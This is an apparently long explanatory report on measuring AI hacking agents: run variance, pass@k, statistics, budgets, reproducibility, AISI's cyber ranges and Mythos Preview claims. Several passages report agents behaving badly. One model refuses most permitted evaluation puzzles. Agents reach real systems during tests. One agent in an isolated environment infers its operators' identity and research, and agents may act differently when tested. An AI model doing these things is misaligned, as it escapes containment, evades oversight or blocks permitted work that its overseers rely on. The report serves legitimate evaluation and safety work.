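The GPT-5 version is cheap to run, but the cost of an hour's checking per report eliminates its price advantage over the mixed version, because it produced three fewer valid findings from the same number of reports. Both versions cost more than the professionals once a supervisor's pay is included.

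The result depends on the wage assumed. A salary leaves out an employer's other costs, and the study paid its participants $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, each of the professionals' valid findings would cost about $350 including checking, well above either version of ARTEMIS even with a supervisor. The professionals' 69 valid reports covered only 49 different flaws, so a client who hired all ten would pay more for each distinct flaw than the figure in the table. Hiring only the best of them, at $60 an hour, would lower the cost to $106 per finding.

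## Repeated runs, budgets and reproducibility

Each ARTEMIS score comes from a single run, and so does each cost per finding calculated from it. If Lin and colleagues had run the same configuration again, it would probably have found a somewhat different set of flaws, even on an unchanged network.

### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model produces text by drawing each word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list. An agent's early choices, such as which machine to examine first, determine what it sees next. Small early differences can therefore lead to very different outcomes, as Abdelnabi and colleagues point out.

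*Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who repeated a scan of unchanged code with the same model version and got different numbers of findings. It also shows that if a run involves L random decisions, each with a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, two runs will match throughout with a probability of at most κ^L. When κ is 0.99, this bound is 37% for 100 decisions and under 1% for 500.

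Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's choices less random, but even a temperature of zero does not remove all variation. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a model at temperature zero classified 200 add-on packages for AI agents, and 11 of the classifications changed between runs. The paper attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and possible changes in how the provider runs the model.

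Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured the variation on a larger scale. Four older or small models each made 100 attempts to break into a server with three deliberately weak services:

| Services exploited | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
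| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 |

Someone who ran Qwen only once could have concluded either that it always succeeds or that it is useless. Even runs with the same result could differ, as each of GPT-4o-mini's 56 complete successes followed a different sequence of attack phases.

Results also vary between runs in open-ended searches for flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 set-ups twice each on the code of a real product. Of the flaws found in either run, the share that appeared in both ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the set-up. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, with the small model GPT-5 mini. On average, three scans found 75.8% of everything the ten found together, and five found 85.7%. Of the findings that the agent judged to be bugs more than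 once within a scan, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of those it judged to be bugs only once.

### One attempt or many

The measure pass@1 is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in one attempt. Evaluators often estimate it by making several attempts and averaging the results. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

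pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. Both numbers describe the same agent.

Published figures mix these measures, sometimes within one company. Epoch AI listed the ones in use in June 2026 when it built its combined index. The last column here shows what each would report for an agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task:

| Test | Measure | Reported score |
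|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench | pass@1, averaged | 10% |
| Anthropic's SCONE-bench | pass@8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's security puzzles | pass@12, from 16 attempts | 72% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | pass@16 | 81% |

The number of attempts alone does not show which success measure an evaluation used. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on each Cybench puzzle 30 times and Claude Mythos Preview 10 times, but it reported pass@1 for both. The repeats made the estimates more precise without giving either model extra chances to succeed.

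OpenAI's pass@12 is harder to interpret. The company makes 16 attempts (or "rollouts") at each puzzle and records the result "over the best set of rollouts". The usual estimate of pass@12 averages over every possible group of 12 attempts. If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, three-quarters of those groups include it, so the puzzle scores 75%. If OpenAI instead picks the most successful group, the same puzzle scores 100%.

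The formula also can't convert a benchmark's average pass@1 into its pass@k, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 10%. Real results fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. Most of its first-attempt failures were evidently on tasks that it couldn't solve with three more attempts.

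A high pass@k is a reasonable indicator of the threat from an attacker who can retry cheaply and tell when an attempt has worked. It is less informative about a penetration test that a client buys once. On a live network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders or crash a service. A client who schedules regular tests may care more about whether the agent succeeds every time. Gemini's 85% in Erdem's test, the best of the four, would give only a 61% chance of three complete successes in a row.

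### How much ten runs can show

Suppose agent A completes a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and agent B in 3 of 10. A's observed success rate is twice B's, but with only ten attempts each, both rates could differ considerably from what the agents would achieve over thousands. A confidence interval shows how large that difference might be. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for success rates, is 31% to 83% for A and 11% to 60% for B. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

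Fisher's exact test compares the agents directly by giving the probability of a gap at least this large if they were equally good. Here that probability is about 0.37, so the result is only weak evidence that A is better, but it is not evidence that the agents are equal. If the same rates held over 40 attempts each (24 successes against 12), p would fall to about 0.01, even though the two intervals would still overlap by about one percentage point. Overlapping intervals alone therefore do not show that a difference is due to luck.

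Counts this small are common in the most expensive tests. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The confidence interval for 0 of 10 is 0% to 28%, and Fisher's test for 3 against 0 gives p = 0.21. A single completion proves that a model can complete the network, but ten attempts leave much doubt about how much more often it would succeed than a model that failed all ten.

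A perfect score on a small sample also leaves the true success rate uncertain. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 of the newer smart-contract cases in SCONE-bench within eight attempts each. If those cases are treated as a random sample, the confidence interval for the success rate is 76% to 100%, so the model might still fail on nearly a quarter of similar contracts.

Erdem's 100 runs per model give much narrower intervals, about 77% to 91% for Gemini and 18% to 34% for Qwen. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But extra runs on one server only make the estimates for that server more precise, and an evaluator needs more targets to learn whether the result holds elsewhere.

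### Significance and effect size with three runs

Scores such as F1 need a different test because they are not simple counts of successes. Hackian's 12.28-point lead over Claude Code, for example, comes from three runs of each agent. Ethiack reported p = 0.0206 and a Cohen's d of 3.048 for that difference.

The p-value comes from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both agents are equally erratic. If the agents had the same true average, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Cohen's d measures the size of the gap relative to the variation between runs:

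d = difference between the averages ÷ typical spread of the runs

A d of 3.048 for a gap of 12.28 points implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. Researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large, so Hackian's lead was very large compared with the variation Ethiack saw between runs.

But three runs are too few to measure that variation well. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a measured spread of 4 points is compatible with a true spread of about 2.4 to 11.6. Small samples also tend to inflate d, and the standard correction lowers it to about 2.4. The 95% interval for the lead is roughly 3 to 21 points. Hackian was probably better than Claude Code on those three applications, but its advantage could be modest or huge.

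Conde and colleagues explain why they report both p and d. PentAGI beat Strix by 12.35 points with the same model, almost the same gap as Hackian's, but p was 0.0577 because the runs varied more. A reader who looked only at the 0.05 threshold would accept Hackian's lead and dismiss PentAGI's, although the d of 2.168 suggests that PentAGI's lead was also substantial.

Running many tests makes false positives more likely. Conde and colleagues' main table compares six pairs of set-ups on four measures, which makes 24 tests. If no set-up were truly better than any other, about one of the 24 tests would still, on average, give a p-value below 0.05. Erdem corrected for this across 37 tests, which raised one comparison's p-value from 0.009 to 0.052, so Erdem no longer counted it as significant. A vendor that measures precision, recall, severity and speed but advertises only its best result should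 say how many comparisons it made.

If Ethiack's list of known flaws favours Hackian, the comparison is biased, and more runs would lower the p-value without correcting that bias.

### How budgets change the result

Every test limits what an agent may spend, whether in money, time, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or steps. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how much a money limit matters. They ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench puzzles, in one scaffold, with a limit of $2.10 in model fees per attempt for most models. They then went back through the completed runs and counted as failures any that had cost more than $0.80:

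| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4 to 17) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10 to 29) |

The order stays the same, but the higher limit narrows the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from 36 points to 20. A tester who gave the models unequal limits could easily mislead readers. In the study's main results, Opus 4.8 with a $2.10 limit solved 76.2%, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash with $0.80, although DeepSeek was clearly ahead at equal limits.

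The agents did not know about the spending limit. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might have worked more economically, so the lower scores may somewhat understate what agents can do on a limited budget.

Ranking the models by cost per solved puzzle changes the order. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate and cost $1.16 per solved puzzle, while DeepSeek V4 Flash with the $0.80 limit cost $1.03. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest, at $0.42, because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and a refusal costs almost nothing, but it solved only 9.4% of the puzzles. Reports of cost per solved puzzle should therefore include the success rate.

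Results depend on whether the limit is set in steps, dollars or time, as well as on its size. DeepSeek V4 Flash used its tools about 145 times per attempt, and GPT-5.5 about 21 times. DeepSeek was still solving puzzles after 800 tool uses, while most models had levelled off by about 50. A limit of 50 steps would therefore lower DeepSeek's score far more than a dollar limit, which favours models with cheap tokens. A time limit would favour models whose providers respond fastest. In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-step limit in 23 runs before exploiting all three services.

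A fair comparison between a cheap agent and an expensive one should include their results at the same total cost, because the cheap agent can make more attempts. For example, if one agent succeeds 40% of the time at $20 per attempt and another succeeds 15% of the time at $2, the first is better when each gets one attempt. But $20 buys ten attempts with the second, which would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. In an open-ended search, several cheaper models may also find different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct flaws across all their set-ups, and the best single set-up found only 60.4% of them in two runs.

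### What others need to repeat a test

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs enough detail to run the same agent, on the same target, under the same rules:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of the runs, and whether safety filters were on |
| Scaffold | Code or version, tools, memory and settings such as temperature |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including any hints about the target |
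| Targets | Software versions, configuration, and the list of known flaws |
| Limits | Money, tokens, time and steps per attempt |
| Runs | Number of attempts, the measure reported, and the spread of results |
| Exclusions | Runs left out or repeated, with reasons |
| Traces | The record of each run, or of a sample chosen by a stated rule |

A model's name is not enough to reproduce a result, because a provider may change the model behind it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* warns of this. Some scores for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, come from an earlier version than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Conde and colleagues advise running two agents in parallel, or as close together in time as possible, so that a change at the provider affects both.

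The type of account can matter even more. Kassianik and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on Cybench, then tested them again after OpenAI had verified the account:

| Puzzles solved | Before verification | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% |

The ranking reversed. Most of Sol's improvement probably came from refusing less often, since refusals had accounted for nearly all its failures. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the date and the provider's systems may also have had an effect. Either way, someone who repeated the test with a different account could get a different winner.

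Excluding runs can have just as large an effect. During Erdem's Claude runs, Anthropic's service was overloaded, and the errors cut 39 of the 100 runs short. Erdem's software recorded these errors as refusals, and an early draft described them that way. A later check of the logs found that Claude had never refused. In the 58 runs without these errors, Claude exploited all three services every time. Claude therefore ranks second with 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures, and first with 100% if they are excluded.

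Both treatments of outages are reasonable, because outages affect customers who depend on the provider, but a researcher measuring what the model can do should exclude them. A separate review of the test software's code found that Erdem had set a temperature of 0.3 for three models but left it unset for Claude, which ran at the default of 1.0. This makes the comparison between models less controlled, but Erdem reported both mistakes, so readers can take them into account.

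*Agentic Security* recommends that vendors say which kind of repeatability they offer. Two runs almost never take identical steps, but a tool can still produce similar reports if it merges repeated findings and assigns severity by fixed rules. If a vendor doesn't explain this, a customer who expects identical results will lose trust in the tool when the numbers change.

### What research papers disclose

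Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to 2025 that describe 18 prototype agents. Every paper gave success rates and discussed what went wrong in failed runs. The details needed to repeat the tests were much patchier:

- **Number of runs.** The median was 5 per model. Two prototypes had only one run, and the review's table leaves the number blank for four. The text gives a maximum of 6, but the table lists one study with 10.
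- **Limits.** Half the prototypes had a stated limit, either from 15 to 60 steps or from 10 minutes to 48 hours.
- **Cost.** Ten of the 18 evaluations reported it in dollars.
- **Targets.** Of six test environments that researchers had built themselves, one was public and two used named, published flaws that others could set up again. The other three papers gave only broad categories of attack.

Happe and Cito recommend at least 5 runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps. They based both numbers on the averages in the papers, not on how precise a result needs to be. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs on one task, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 23% to 88%. Five runs on each of a hundred tasks would be far more informative, so the right number of runs depends on how many targets there are and how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

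The review covered academic papers, not vendors' announcements. Academics had good reason to describe their methods because reviewers and other researchers would ask about them. XBOW's 2024 comparison with five professionals would have done poorly on the same list because it did not name the models or give the number of attempts.

### Why evaluators hold details back

Erdem could publish almost everything: all 400 logs, the test software and the files for rebuilding the server. The weaknesses were simple and planted, so the release put nobody at risk. More realistic tests are harder to publish in full.

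Galea Curmi and Wilde looked for unknown flaws in a real product. They use a codename for the product while its maintainers deal with the reports, and they removed parts of their prompts. Their scaffold is open source, so an outsider can run the same tool but can't check the 265 flaws. Some indirect evidence suggests that the method works. The same process found flaws in other open-source software, and two public vulnerability records, for Axios and python-multipart, credit one of the researchers. Evaluators can usually name a flaw safely once it has been repaired, so delayed disclosure lets readers check at least some results later.

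Outsiders can't repeat a test of a closed product without access to it. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse also make results hard to reproduce. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest hacking scores without the safeguards of the released model, and planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. A researcher with the ordinary version could follow the published method exactly and still get a much lower score, which would not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. Private access for checkers, such as the UK AI Security Institute has had to OpenAI's agents, partly solves this. The public no longer has to rely on the vendor alone, although it does have to trust the checker.

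Publishing the tasks also risks contamination. To limit this, Happe and Cito suggest changing the usernames, passwords and file paths in each copy of a test. An evaluator could then publish one copy and use a private one for scoring. This would prevent a model from using a memorized password, but not a memorized attack method.

None of these reasons applies to the number of runs, the limits, the measure or the rule for exclusions. A vendor can publish all four without helping an attacker or revealing how its product works.

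## The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes most of these details for its cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Its results are among the best independent evidence available. It also lists at length what its tests leave out, and readers have to work out how each omission affects the conclusion.

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI wanted its own ranges to have several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. The ranges still had no defensive tools in April 2026, more than a year after the talk.

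AISI credits the US security company SpecterOps with helping to design and build the ranges. SpecterOps also offers ready-made and custom ranges to other organisations that evaluate AI (*Cyber Ranges for AI*). It therefore benefits when ranges attract attention, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network with around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without login details and has to obtain them as it moves from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps.

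The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system. The simulation includes both ordinary office computing and operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

In April 2026, AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It updated them in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after Anthropic supplied a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

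| Published | Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, which means the other seven averaged only about 18. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from those three runs.

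Each checkpoint had ten attempts, so chance alone could easily explain the rise from 3 completions to 6. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release.

GPT-5.5's figure also changed, from 2 completions in April to 3 in May, and AISI does not explain the change in its May post. AISI first gave Mythos Preview a 73% success rate on its expert-level puzzles, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% from AISI's next evaluation. A few extra runs or a revised set of tasks could account for differences this small.

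AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also treated the earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower as weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the checkpoint got stuck in the office computing part of the range.

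A larger token budget might also have turned some of the failures into successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

### AISI's time horizons

The ranges test whether a model can finish one long attack. AISI tracks progress over time with a larger set of self-contained tasks that test skills such as web exploitation. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability.

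AISI's May post defines time horizons at an 80% success rate. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes, which means the model would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If a time horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of:

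growth = 2^(m ÷ d)

A time horizon that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. After a year, a 16-minute horizon would be about 45 minutes at the slower rate and a little over 90 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than projected from either rate. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the tasks had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed its token limit. Without harder tasks, AISI can't find the task length at which these models start to fail.

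That token limit is 2.5 million per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit low to compare old and new models, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes every model look weaker than it is. It probably also makes progress look slower, since AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets.

The human times are another weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, including few of the longest, and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend does not depend on one model. But this check can't detect errors in the human times, because those affect every model's score.

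METR's results on software tasks support AISI's estimate. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. METR uses different tasks, so errors in AISI's task times can't explain the agreement.

AISI leaves its ranges out of the time-horizon calculation because it had only two. Completing The Last Ones therefore doesn't give a model a time horizon of 20 hours. Even the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished it in 60% of attempts, below the 80% that AISI's measure requires.

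### Zero Energy

By the spring of 2026, AISI needed harder tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* agreed with AISI that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines might soon saturate, and called for tests with active defenders.

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, was much better protected than The Last Ones, though it had no active defenders. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for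 administrators and automated security software on the machines.

In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. A success there is more impressive because the agent has to find a way through that the designers did not prepare. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since the network might have had no usable way through.

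The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI gave them no login details, no internet access and no advice on how to proceed. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
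| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Counting it as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%, but success rate doesn't separate the two Astra models either way. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper, taking a little over a third of the time and costing about 40% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

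The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline is GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to reports that contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range. Building a secure network and breaking into one are different jobs, so a fair comparison would use the time human attackers take on the same network.

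AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is some reason to expect the ability to carry over to other targets, because an agent that only tried known techniques one after another would be less likely to cope with an unfamiliar network. But the evidence still comes from only one network, however many times the models attacked it.

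### How the disclosed limits change the conclusion

AISI's central claim is that the models compromised a more secure network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted. Some of the limits it disclosed weaken this claim by giving a reason to doubt part of it. Others narrow it to particular conditions, and a few leave it standing. They also bias the estimate of the models' abilities in different directions:

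| Limit | Effect on the claim | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Narrows it to models without safeguards | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| No human or AI defenders | Narrows it to networks that nobody is watching | Overstates success against a company with a security team |
| Some Windows protections off | Weakens the description "more secure" | Overstates |
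| No software updates from September 2026 or later | Weakens it slightly | Overstates success against an up-to-date network |
| More internal access than intended | Narrows it to attackers who are already inside | Overstates the ability to break in from outside |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Narrows it to an unusual kind of network | Unclear |
| Narrow goal | Leaves it standing | Overstates only if readers assume a complete attack |
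| No internet access | Leaves it standing | Probably understates |
| Limited budget and scaffold, no human guidance | Leaves it standing | Understates |

The extra internal access, which came from a configuration error, matters most. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold in the network, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take control once they are inside, but not that they could have broken in from outside.

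The error affects comparisons less. The Last Ones also starts with the attacker having access to the network, so the error made Zero Energy more like the earlier test in that respect. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, which suggests the head start was not enough by itself. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The absence of defenders is probably the next most important limit. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of adding AI defenders to other simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders, depending on the network and the model, and 0–55% of the time with them. In one scenario, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack completely and lost none of 15 machines. In another, the attacker still got through but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

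Those attackers used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the direction very likely does. A median run of 15 hours would also give a security team plenty of time to notice the attack. But AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection, and a model trying to stay hidden might behave quite differently.

AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on the simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which helps protect stored login secrets. How much this helped the models depends on whether their attacks involved anything those features protect. The network also lacked the latest software updates, so recently patched flaws may still have been open. This condition is less artificial than the missing protections, because many real companies are slow to install updates.

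The size of the network could bias the result either way, so a larger, more realistic network would not necessarily have been harder to attack. Thesis9 notes that a small network has fewer ways in but also less for an attacker to navigate. Real companies have employees who make mistakes and poorly maintained old systems, both of which help attackers. They also commonly use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked.

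A run ended once the agent had recovered a particular administrator's credential, so AISI did not show that the models could keep their access, steal the company's research or damage its systems. Still, administrative control would put an attacker in a strong position to attempt all three.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and extra vetting for users who want broader access. The result is therefore more relevant to approved users with fewer restrictions, and to anyone who defeats the safeguards, than to the public.

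AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could have improved them, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. These are good reasons to think the models can do more on this range than AISI saw. But the models could do worse against real companies than they did here, because the lack of defenders and the extra access made the test easier.

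In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of part of one small, fairly well-protected network in all 12 attempts. Its safeguards were off, it started with a foothold inside the network, and nobody was defending the network. This is still a much stronger result than any model had achieved on The Last Ones in the spring.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's risk scale. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The evidence that the attacks were new is strong. Whether they were end-to-end attacks on a hardened target is more debatable, because of the head start and the disabled protections. OpenAI had already reached the same rating from its own tests, so the rating did not depend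 on Zero Energy alone.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that these models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC helped to review the range, so its judgement of the evidence is not fully independent. The advice is reasonable even on the narrower reading of the result, because a company can't count on denying every attacker a first foothold.

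Zero Energy will be less useful for measuring the next models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can still compare times and costs, and it plans to test other developers' models. Until it does, Zero Energy can't show whether OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's.

### The security of test environments

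*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026.

On 12 November, the Australian government's cybersecurity website published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for organisations that test agents with access to tools, login details or networks, especially with the models' safeguards reduced or off. It tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it as few permissions as possible, use login details that expire quickly and that staff can cancel, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

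The guidance warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. This is important for tests like AISI's, because they switch off the safeguards and AISI's study of cheating found that agents don't always follow the rules.

Containment is hard even for specialists. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had, despite AISI's precautions, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much may also be able to tell that it is being tested, and might then behave differently than it would on a client's network.

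The configuration error in Zero Energy shows why containment needs more than one layer. It gave the models access that AISI had not intended, but the range had no internet connection, so another barrier still separated the agents from outside systems. Cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic, but when models run with their safeguards off, somewhat underestimating their ability is a small problem compared with the risk to people outside the test.

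## Testing a developer's claim against outside evidence: Claude Mythos Preview

Few claims about hacking ability have had as much outside checking as those about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Besides AISI's range results, the public record includes follow-up figures from Anthropic, a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, and reports from several organisations on what the model found in their software. Sceptics have argued that much cheaper models could have done the same. Newer models, including Anthropic's own later Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have since overtaken Mythos Preview.

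### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme of the same name. Eleven launch partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to run it.

The developer claimed in its announcement that the model had found "thousands" of high-severity flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That could mean as few as one in each, so most of the thousands might be in less well-defended software.

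*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published the same day, gives more detail on the exploitation claim. It reports that the model could find and then exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

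Others soon made the claims bigger. The podcast host Rob Wiblin called the model "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but later said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he regretted the line. He pointed out that a model might find serious flaws in a system and still be unable to link enough of them together to break in.

### The sceptics' case

Six days into the programme, the security blog flyingpenguin published a long polemic, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. It pointed out that seven of the 244 pages in Anthropic's technical report on the model covered hacking. Those pages had no count or list of new flaws, no severity table and no false-positive rate. The word "thousands" came from Anthropic's announcement and blog post. No partner had yet confirmed a specific finding. The $100 million was credit for using the product being tested.

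Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the list of flaws, because over 99% of them were still unpatched. It also left out a severity table and a false-positive rate, and the same reason doesn't apply to those because neither would have helped an attacker.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes of 15 documents instead of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a file. When Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Wiblin counts this in Anthropic's favour, since a bluff would eventually be exposed. But a matching hash doesn't show that the file describes a real flaw, and 15 documents cover very few of the thousands of flaws claimed.

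The only figures on the quality of those thousands of flaws came from 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. A random sample of that size would give a fairly precise estimate, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 93%, although critics complained that it was too small. The main weakness is that the sample probably wasn't random, because Anthropic sent the flaws it judged most severe to reviewers first.

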